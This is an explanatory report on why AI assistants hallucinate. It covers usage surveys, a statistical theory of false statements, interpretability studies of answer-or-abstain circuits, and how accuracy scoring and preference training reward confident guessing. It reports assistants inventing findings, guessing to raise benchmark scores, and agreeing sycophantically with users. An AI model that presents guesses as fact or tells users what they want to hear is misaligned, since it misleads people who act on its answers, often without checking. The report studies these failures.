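# Hallucination in AI Personal Assistants: Causes, Harms and Safe Use

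## What hallucination is and what users ask of an assistant

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. It reads just like the true statements around it. People use the word mostly about chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Many people now use these products as personal assistants to answer questions, summarise documents, search the web and run errands.

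Sam Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes a clear case of hallucination. In April 2026 he asked Claude to summarise *Rhyme and reason* (Illingworth and Jack, 2018), a research paper he had written with Kirsten Jack. Claude wrote that the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%, and also got the year wrong. The study had nothing to do with memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in it. Illingworth and Jack had run poetry workshops with two community groups, one in Manchester for people living with mental health needs and one in Bristol for refugees and people seeking asylum. They then analysed the poems to learn what the participants knew and thought about environmental change.

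Another reader would have had almost no way to tell from the summary that the 27% was invented. The summary was well written and sounded like an abstract, and a figure like 27% suggests that somebody measured something. The full title might have raised a doubt, since it is about using poetry to talk to underserved audiences about environmental change, but such a study could easily have tested what those audiences remembered. To be sure, the reader would have had to check the paper, and people ask for a summary so that they don't have to read the paper.

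### How an assistant produces an answer

A large language model (here "model") writes an assistant's answers. It is a program that developers have trained on text to predict the next piece of text. The assistant is the whole product, which also includes the chat window, the memory of earlier conversations and any tools it can use.

The model writes an answer one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it takes in all the text so far, including the user's question, and assigns a probability to every piece that could come next. The software picks one of the likelier candidates, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a signal that the answer is complete. Suppose the text ends with "poetry boosts memory by". In published prose, a number very often follows such a phrase, so a number is a likely continuation whether or not any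 study supports it. The basic procedure has no step for looking the number up.

The probabilities come from training, which has two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, software runs the model through a very large collection of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts each next word a little better. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model has to approximate the overall pattern of language from fluent examples. It still picks up a great deal of real knowledge, because facts such as the capital of Australia help it predict sentences about Australia. The same process also produces false statements, as the next section explains.

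After pretraining, a model continues text rather than answering people. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, as if it were completing an exam paper. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on example conversations, people's ratings of its answers and tasks that a program can score. The model still predicts the next piece of text, but helpful replies become far more probable. Replies like "I don't know" also become more probable, though how much varies.

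An assistant may also have search and other tools. To search, the model writes a query, the assistant's software runs it, and the results go into the text that the model continues. Calculators, calendars and the user's own files work in much the same way. Supplying a model with material on which to base its answer is called grounding. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI announced a health feature that lets users in the United States connect their medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*). Grounding gives the model better material, but the model still composes its answer piece by piece and can depart from that material.

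### What counts as a hallucination

OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Its example concerns Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers behind the work. Asked for the title of his doctoral dissertation, a widely used chatbot gave three different answers, all wrong, and it did no better with his birthday. (The random choice among likely words is one reason why the same question can bring three different answers.)

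The definition at the start of this section covers "unsupported" as well as "false" statements because much of an assistant's work concerns documents. If a user uploads a lease and the summary gives a notice period that the lease never mentions, that period is a hallucination even if it happens to match local law. The definition also covers only statements presented as fact, so it excludes fiction the user asked for and guesses that are openly uncertain. A guess such as "possibly September, but I'm not sure" may be wrong, but the reader can see that it is uncertain.

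An assistant that lacks an answer can hedge or abstain, both of which are better than inventing one. Abstaining means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know" or asking for more information. It has a drawback that shows up in the usual measure of quality, accuracy, which is the share of all questions answered correctly and counts abstentions as not correct. A hedge is useful only if the assistant is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers that a well-calibrated assistant gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right. The confidence threshold is how sure the assistant should be before it answers, and it depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

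Some hallucinations contradict facts about the world, and others contradict a document that the user supplied. The two kinds need different checks. A user can catch a wrong notice period by rereading the lease they supplied, but has to find a reliable record to catch a wrong birthday. An answer can also pass one check and fail the other, as when an assistant accurately summarises a mistaken web page. Illingworth does not say whether he gave Claude the paper or only its title, so his case could be either kind.

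He writes that he now rarely sees invented references. Instead, he sees overclaims, where the summary of a real source says more than the source does, for instance by reporting a correlation as a cause. He cites a comparison of 4,900 AI summaries with the original scientific texts, in which most of the ten models tested generalised more broadly than the texts did. Overclaims count as hallucinations here because they are unsupported. They are harder to spot than a made-up number because the source exists and is on the right topic.

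Several other failures resemble hallucination:

- **Lying** requires a speaker who believes one thing and says another in order to deceive. To call a statement a hallucination is to say something about the statement and its support, and nothing about any intention behind it.
- **Outdated information** was once correct. The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* reported in 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users. An assistant that repeats the figure today is wrong because its text is old. Strictly, this too is a false statement presented as fact, but it has a cause of its own and a simpler cure, namely a newer source.
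- **Sycophancy** means telling users what they want to hear. A user insists on a wrong date and the assistant agrees. Here the falsehood came from the user, and the same assistant might have given the right date to someone who had merely asked.

Some researchers prefer the word "confabulation" to "hallucination". The computer scientist Mary Shaw objects that "hallucination" treats software as a person and makes plain errors sound like quirks. Hicks, Humphries and Slater, in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, argue for "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech made without concern for whether it is true.

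### What people ask, and how many of them

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), dated 29 September, reported 1.2 billion weekly users. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of US adults used AI chatbots in late June 2026, compared with 49% in February, a difference about the size of the survey's margin of error.

In the February survey, 42% of US adults said they used chatbots to search for information, and 38% of employed adults said they used them for tasks at work, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. A fifth used them for medical advice, a fifth for diet and fitness information, and a tenth for emotional support. OpenAI classifies the messages themselves, and its *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* lists practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as the leading uses in 2026. Practical guidance includes how-to advice,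 schoolwork and exercise tips. In most of these uses other than writing, the user wants information and will probably act on it.

Health has the most figures, and they are easy to confuse because they count different things. When OpenAI launched its health feature in July 2026, it reported that more than 300 million people a week asked ChatGPT health-related questions. Six months earlier, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) had put the number at one in four of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users, or about 200 million a week, and reported that more than 5% of all messages were about healthcare.

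Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* found that 10.2% of the 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations it studied were mainly about health and medicine, more than any of the other 27 subjects. A wider count that includes emotional support comes to 22%. The conversations date from July 2025 to June 2026 and were shared by a panel of volunteers in the United States. These results don't conflict with OpenAI's lower figure of 5%, which is a share of individual messages worldwide.

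Survey wording also makes a difference. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one health reason. That survey ran in June, only four months after the one that found 20% using them for medical advice. It offered eight separate reasons, including understanding lab results and getting information quickly, so much of the gap probably comes from the questions. The individual answers are more informative, with 25% of adults using a chatbot to figure out what is causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

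Legal and financial questions are harder to count. In the Rutgers panel, 7.8% of conversations involved politics, government or law. Just over half of those concerned the user's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation.

### Why it is both a usability and a safety problem

An answer that must always be checked saves little work, which is the usability problem. Illingworth estimates that opening a source and checking one figure takes about two minutes, and reading around it perhaps ten. Checking a single number is quick, but at two minutes each, checking fifteen factual statements takes half an hour, by which time the user could have looked the subject up without help.

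Users respond by checking some answers but not others. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 adults in the United States who used AI at least monthly. In May 2025, 81% of them said that a chatbot had given them false or inaccurate information in the past 30 days. Yet only 14 of the 1,000 always verified what they were told, and 39 never did. One of eight users interviewed for the study said that in a rush she would probably skip the sources, because checking them meant "extra work". Checking selectively is sensible if people pick the right answers to check, but fewer than four in ten of those surveyed named an important or high-stakes subject as a reason for double-checking. Whether an answer looks suspicious is not a reliable guide either, as the 27% figure shows.

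Conversation records suggest even less checking. In a Rutgers University study of political conversations, users asked for evidence in 0.22% of conversations and brought in an outside source in 0.36%. These figures must understate total checking, because chat records don't show when a user opens another browser tab, and looking things up online was among the most common checks in the survey by Warren and colleagues. Surveys rely on self-reports, so the true rate presumably lies somewhere between the two.

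The safety problem is that people act on answers they did not check. Accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong is called overreliance, and some users may not get a second opinion that would correct the error. *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026) describes a 42-year-old woman in Texas who takes weight-loss injections and asks ChatGPT about her symptoms instead of calling her doctor. Other users can't afford a doctor. HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026) reports that in a Gallup survey from the last three months of 2025, among people who had used AI for health information in the previous 30 days, 27% said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% said they were unable to.

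Better models ease the first problem but not necessarily the second. Illingworth writes that "the trouble with fewer mistakes is that we stop looking for them". In a hypothetical case where 10% of answers are wrong and a user checks nine in ten, errors slip through in 1% of answers. If the error rate falls to 2% and the same user, now more trusting, checks only four in ten, errors slip through in 1.2%. A lower error rate therefore does not by itself make the user safer, though whether people relax their checking that much is an empirical question.

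An assistant also cannot avoid the problem by refusing to answer. OpenAI describes the case of Ayrin Santoso, a tax professional in San Francisco whose mother, in Indonesia, had suddenly lost vision. The family blamed fatigue. Santoso described the symptoms to ChatGPT, which warned of a possible hypertensive crisis and stroke. Her mother measured her blood pressure, found that the warning was justified and went to hospital. OpenAI chose the story to promote its product, so it does not show how often such advice is right, but a refusal would plainly have been worse for this family. They were also lucky that they could check the answer at home with a blood-pressure monitor before acting on it. Users cannot test a tax deadline or a drug dose this way, and have to find the source to check it.

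## Why a language model produces false statements

Language models rarely misspell a word or forget to close a bracket, yet they make up birthdays and book titles. An explanation of hallucination has to account for this difference. The best-developed one is a statistical argument by Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, released through OpenAI in September 2025 and published in revised form in *Nature* in 2026. It covers the training text and the statements a model produces, but not the processes that connect them. Other researchers have studied the inside of models and found some of the mechanisms that make an assistant answer or decline.

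Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, assume that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, and a model can repeat them. But if a model trained on error-free text also produces false statements, then correcting the text cannot fully prevent them.

OpenAI explains the idea with pet photographs. Software can learn to tell cats from dogs from millions of labelled photos, because cats and dogs look different. If the labels gave each pet's birthday instead, no software, however advanced, could learn to work out the birthday from a new photo, because nothing in the photo depends on it. Similarly, a language model can learn spelling from patterns in text, but it can't work out a stranger's date of birth that way.

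### Writing statements and judging them

The proof compares writing statements, which is what a language model does, with judging whether a given statement is valid. Judging is a classification problem, and statisticians already understand well why classifiers make mistakes. Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model that judges badly must also write false statements.

The argument starts with all the plausible statements in some domain and divides them into errors and valid statements, which include "I don't know." It then considers a hypothetical test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn in proportion to how often they appear in the training text, and half are errors picked at random.

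Any language model can take this test without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every piece of text. The rule is to label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a cutoff, and an error otherwise. The cutoff is one divided by the number of possible errors. The misclassification rate is the share of test items that this rule gets wrong. The theorem relates it to the share of the model's own output that is false:

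error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − calibration gap

The factor of two arises because errors make up only half of the test, so each error has a weight of half the cutoff. If the rule wrongly accepts an error, the model must be producing that error with a probability above the cutoff, which is more than twice its weight in the test. The rule can also wrongly reject a valid statement if the model gives it too little probability. In a calibrated model, the missing probability has to go to other statements below the cutoff, and nearly all of those are errors.

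The first correction term, the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, is small when errors far outnumber valid statements. A birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates for each right one. For a true-or-false question the ratio is one, so the formula is useless. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions.

The calibration gap is calculated from the statements to which the model gives a probability above the cutoff. It is the difference between the sum of those probabilities and the share of the training text that the same statements make up. A small gap is a weak requirement, since even a model that gave every statement the same probability would have no gap. This kind of calibration also differs from the calibration of an assistant's stated confidence.

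Pretraining tends to close the gap. If a gap remained, scaling the probabilities of all those statements up or down together would improve the model's predictions, so training would not yet have reached its optimum. The OpenAI preprint reproduces measurements that fit this argument. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained GPT-4 model was well calibrated, and it became less so after post-training.

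Suppose, for example, that the training text never mentions one person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the cutoff of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is one half. The formula doubles this rate, then subtracts 1/364 and the calibration gap, which is zero here because no date is above the cutoff. This gives a minimum error rate of 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

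### Facts that appear only once

A real collection of text contains some people's birthdays and not others. The share of facts that appear exactly once, which Kalai and colleagues call the singleton rate, gives an estimate of how much is missing. They prove that for arbitrary facts, which nobody could derive from a pattern, a pretrained model's error rate is at least about the singleton rate. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

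Alan Turing devised a way to use past observations to estimate "missing mass", the probability that the next observation will be something new. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the log. Any of those 20 would have been a new species if it had come last, so the chance that the next bird is a new species is roughly 20 in 100. In the same way, if 200 of 1,000 birthday mentions concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in the text, there is about a 20% chance that the next birthday to come up is missing from the text.

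The facts that appear only once in the training text therefore indicate how much is missing from it, but they need not be the facts that the model gets wrong. In a supplement to the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues construct a procedure that memorises every fact in the training text, guesses the rest and stays calibrated. Its error rate is about equal to the singleton rate, so the lower bound on errors cannot be much higher.

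If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, training would have produced the same model whatever the true date was. The proof can therefore treat the true date as drawn at random after training. No rule fixed before the draw can then do better than a coin toss at telling the true date from the false ones. The misclassification rate on this part of the test is one half, and doubling it gives the full missing mass.

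The "at least 20%" figure is rounded. The full bound, which holds with 99% probability, is the singleton rate minus three terms: two divided by the number of wrong answers per question, the calibration gap, and a sampling term of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, with no calibration gap, 20% becomes 18.9% with a billion examples and 7.7% with a million, so the bound is informative only for large collections. It also assumes that people ask about the same mix of facts as the training text contains, so errors should be more common for users who ask mostly about obscure people and less common for those who ask about celebrities.

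Most country capitals, by contrast, appear in the training text many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem sets no useful minimum on errors. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong. Einstein's birthday also appears many times, but an ordinary person's date of death may appear in only one obituary. Much of what people ask a personal assistant, such as the opening hours of a village surgery, is similarly rare in the training text.

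Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. Their simplest models predicted each item in a film record (actor, co-star, film, director, genre, year) from the item before it. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. This rise fits the theory. A hallucination rate of only half the share of once-seen facts also fits, because miscalibration rose too, and the theory subtracts miscalibration from that share to get its lower bound on hallucination.

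They also trained four older language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. To make calibration worse on purpose, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. In the smallest T5 model, this cut hallucination by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. The result supports the theory's claim that calibration and hallucination go together, but repeating examples is not much of a remedy. In the GPT-2 models, whose basic design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%. All these models are tiny by current standards. Kalai and Vempala themselves reviewed the paper for the journal that published it.

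### When the model represents the matter poorly

Missing facts cannot explain every error. In May 2025, researchers from OpenAI and a co-author asked several assistants how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The answer is one, which can be found by counting the letters in the question. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with some answers as high as six or seven.

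These models have trouble counting letters because they process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. DeepSeek's models split "DEEPSEEK" into D, EEP, SEE and K, and the letters inside a token are hard for them to access. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. R1 and DeepSeek-V3 probably had similar training data, so the difference in their results suggests that V3 failed because it was a poor model for this task, not because it lacked information.

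In the theorem's terms, a poor model has a high misclassification rate even when its training text contains all the information it needs. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Suppose one sentence begins "She lost it and was completely out of" and another begins "He lost it and was completely out of". The correct endings are "her mind" and "his mind", but a trigram model predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so it must get at least half of these endings wrong, however much text it was trained on.

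Invented references are harder to explain. Authors publicise their work, so most titles appear in several places, such as a personal web page, a journal's site and other people's bibliographies. The singleton rate should therefore be low, yet language models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. This is plausible, but they don't test it, and it makes their theory harder to refute because they can attribute errors on well-documented facts to a poor model.

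False statements have other causes as well. Models repeat mistakes from their training text. They do badly on questions unlike anything in that text, such as whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead. Some problems, such as breaking a good cipher, are too hard for any computer. A user who gets a wrong answer usually can't tell which of these causes produced it.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

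The theorem covers pretrained models, but an assistant has also been through post-training. An assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, which the theorem allows because the assistant's calibration gap is very large. If nine in ten training examples answer the question and one in ten says "I don't know", a model that always says "I don't know" has a gap of 0.9, and the minimum error rate under the bound is then close to zero.

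So a model that never makes errors must be badly calibrated as a predictor of text, and post-training can cause this miscalibration. In a talk about the work with OpenAI, Vempala said that nothing in principle prevents post-training from reducing hallucinations to zero. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining hallucinations to scoring that rewards guessing.

Others have published proofs that hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises the best known, by Xu and colleagues (2024). They define hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and the true answer, and prove that every language model hallucinates on some inputs. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) cites several more proofs, including one by Suzuki and colleagues whose title adds that hallucinations "can be made statistically negligible".

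OpenAI replies in a preprint that hallucinations are inevitable only for pretrained models. Its simple counterexample is a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. The system answers questions in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, does calculations such as 3 + 8, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

The disagreement is mostly about definitions. The counterexample works if hallucination means a false statement presented as fact, as it does in this report, but fails if it means any mismatch with the true answer, because "I don't know" is presumably a mismatch too. Even under this report's definition, the counterexample can answer only a fixed list of questions. It doesn't show how to build a useful assistant, which has to answer new questions and abstain on the right ones. OpenAI's preprint itself cites work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by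 Kleinberg and Mullainathan on a trade-off between avoiding invalid output and producing the full range of valid output.

The theorem's 2024 forerunner, by Kalai and Vempala, assumes that all statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, which is that this assumption would make discovery practically impossible. In science, some untested ideas are much more plausible than others. If half the plausible ideas are true, a model that proposes them will make, on average, one discovery for every hallucination.

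To test this, they trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and varied the share of facts that appeared only once in the training text. Models trained with a larger share of these facts consistently made more discoveries. This narrows the scope of the theory, but the original result still holds for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. Removing rare facts from the training text to reduce hallucination could also make a model less able to come up with anything new.

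*Innovation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by proof. The 2024 bound weakens as the training collection grows, so it did not rule out eliminating hallucination with enough text. Within the same framework, *Innovation* shows that a model whose output goes beyond its training text will very probably hallucinate. More text alone is therefore unlikely to stop a pretrained model from hallucinating, and much depends on how well post-training teaches it to abstain.

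### Circuits for answering and declining

To abstain on the right questions, a model needs some internal signal of what it can and cannot answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found such a signal in two of Google's Gemma 2 models and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

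The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into many separate patterns. Some patterns were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four types of entity. Strengthening the "unknown" pattern made the smallest Gemma model decline nearly all of 100 test questions. Strengthening the "known" pattern made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to answer questions about. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

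The autoencoders were trained on the pretrained models, but the patterns also controlled the behaviour of the chat versions. This suggests that the models developed a signal of familiarity during pretraining and learned to use it during post-training.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced more of the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial assistant released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. For a given question, they mapped which features activated or suppressed which others, then checked the map by changing the features in the real model and watching how its answer changed.

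One test question was which sport Michael Batkin plays. When Haiku merely continued the text, as a pretrained model would, it wrote that Batkin plays pickleball. As an assistant, it wrote that it was sorry but had no definitive record of such a sports figure. The map showed a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. For Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppressed this group, and Haiku answered "Basketball". When the researchers switched on the "known" features for Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, it sometimes gave words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

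The mechanism may also explain some invented references. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Some of the "known" features were weakly active in the Karpathy case, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined there too. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that a familiar name can switch off the default refusal even when the model has no answer to the question. If this is common, users should be especially careful with details about well-known people and works, because an assistant is less likely to decline those questions.

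It is unclear how common this mechanism is. Lindsey and colleagues studied one model and present their cases as proof that such mechanisms exist. Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. Some interventions also failed. For instance, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. The changes that did work had to be very strong. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

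In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (September 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues measured the effect more systematically and in more models. They studied ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), using 1,000 questions from each of three collections. The first collection contained questions with no definitive answer. The second paired questions with passages that might not contain the answer. The third contained questions that required several steps of reasoning, sometimes with a necessary document missing.

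Before a language model writes its first word, it gives every possible token a score. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive difference means the model leans towards answering, and the sign of the difference matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. The difference was generally lower for unanswerable questions, so the models carried some information about answerability. But they still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

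To find the parts of the model responsible, researchers attached an adjustable valve to each processing unit. They tuned all the valves together to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, while applying pressure to open or close them. The units whose valves resisted this pressure mattered to the decision, and they made up a median of 5.2% of all units. Those that favour answering tended to sit in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the lean towards an answer.

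Boosting the abstaining units up to threefold cut the rate of answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it also raised the rate of abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even boosting them a thousandfold did not stop the models from answering unanswerable questions.

Nguyen and colleagues got better results from reading the circuit's activity than from boosting it. They trained a small separate network to decide from that activity whether the model should answer. The network was right 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 69.2% for the models' own leanings toward answering or abstaining, and it wrongly abstained in 12.7% of cases, compared with 32.0%. A network trained on the same number of randomly chosen units outside the circuit averaged only 69.4%, which is good evidence that the circuit matters. The best rival method averaged 79.2%, so the practical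 advantage over existing detectors is small. The network also beat the models' own leanings on two collections of questions not used in its training, and the approach worked for two larger models of 27 and 35 billion parameters.

The findings from Anthropic and from Nguyen and colleagues do not fully agree. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default, and familiarity with a name overrides that default. In the ten smaller models, the tendency to answer builds up first and the signals for abstaining arrive late. The two studies used different models and methods, and one concerned obscure names while the other concerned missing documents. In both cases, however, the model contained a signal against answering that was too weak to prevent the false statement. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, so the circuit they found may or may not be involved when a model gets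 a birthday wrong.

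## Why the false statements sound confident

Post-training somewhat encourages an assistant to abstain or hedge when it doesn't know the answer. But developers compare models using tests that give no credit for declining to answer, which favours guessing. They also train models on ratings from people who tend to mark down hedged answers, which favours stating guesses as fact.

### Why guessing pays

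Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of the 100 questions on a test, and its best guess on each of the other 40 has a one-in-four chance of being right. It scores 60 if it declines to answer those 40, and 60 + 40 × ¼ = 70 on average if it guesses. Guessing also produces an average of 30 false statements, which the test doesn't penalize. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point, which is more than the zero given for "I don't know."

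Kalai and colleagues prove that some guess beats abstaining on any test that gives no credit for abstaining and accepts at least one of a finite list of possible answers. This is because at least one answer on the list must have a chance of being right, however small. The same holds in post-training whenever the program that grades a task gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks used by four influential leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that only one, WildBench, gives even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench grades replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale, giving 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below an answer with invented facts.

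Tests of two OpenAI models show that accuracy is an incomplete measure of performance. Kalai and colleagues gave both models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure. They then repeated the test, telling the models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should make their best guess.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
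| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

The older o4-mini answered more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini on the ordinary test, but it also made nearly four times as many false statements. OpenAI had earlier published slightly different figures that rank the models the same way. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini answered more questions correctly, so it had scored lower on the ordinary test only because it declined to answer so often. Its post-training had reduced guessing but not ended it, and GPT-5-mini was still wrong on 57% of the questions it chose to answer.

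Accuracy scoring can also discourage a remedy that works. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. Gemini's wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%, but its right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. The other three models also gave fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones. A developer who ranked versions by accuracy would have rejected the change for all four models.

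These experiments show that accuracy scores penalise caution. They don't show how much of the guessing in current assistants comes from that penalty, because companies rarely disclose how they weigh such scores in training. OpenAI writes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". GPT-5-mini shows that developers can train a model to abstain if they accept a lower accuracy score.

### Why guesses sound like knowledge

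The assured wording seems to come largely from the part of post-training in which people compare answers. Accuracy scoring does not explain it, because "Possibly 10 September" and "10 September" would normally get the same score if the date is right. In the comparisons, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the assistant so that the reward model scores its answers higher. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters share a preference, even one they are unaware of, the assistant can learn to satisfy it.

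Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for such a tendency in four preference datasets. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure", were also slightly more common in rejected texts. Raters apparently had a slight preference for plain statements over expressions of either doubt or certainty.

The bias in the data is small, but a reward model trained on those collections showed it strongly. It gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Among OpenAI's GPT-3 models, the versions without RLHF used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the RLHF version used more expressions of certainty than hedges. Plain statements are hardly neutral either, since people in a related experiment relied on them about as often as on emphatic ones.

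People often hedge when they know less, so the rejected texts may simply have been worse. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, avoided this problem by attaching a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy of an answer and 0 to 3 to an identical copy. The reward models consistently favoured the high-confidence copy, even when the answer was bad. This bias can be reduced, at least in small models. Leng and colleagues retrained a reward model to favour high confidence only on good answers. With one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this cut calibration error on maths problems by 6.44 percentage points compared with ordinary RLHF, and accuracy rose slightly.

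Both studies tested models that are now outdated, and the bias is not universal. Developers increasingly use AI judges in place of human raters, and some of these judges prefer hedged answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined answers about images that GPT-4V had rated. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. In a description of a picture, though, "appears to be" may be a stylistic habit that has little to do with how likely the statement is to be true. Rewarding more hedges helps users only if the model hedges on the answers it gets wrong.

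### What post-training does to calibration

Post-training can also distort the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, as it did in GPT-4, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats this as an established pattern. Researchers usually measure the distortion with expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right, and average the gaps.

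Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured overconfidence on multiple-choice questions in six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but also raised calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 6 points to 19. Putting the questions in the chat format that assistants use raised the error by almost 3 more points.

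Preference training may be the main cause of this overconfidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of one Mistral model. The pretrained version and a version trained further on example conversations were fairly well calibrated. A version also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model, was significantly miscalibrated. Training on examples uses the same kind of objective as pretraining, which penalises probabilities that don't match the data. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and its standard form sets no limit on how far.

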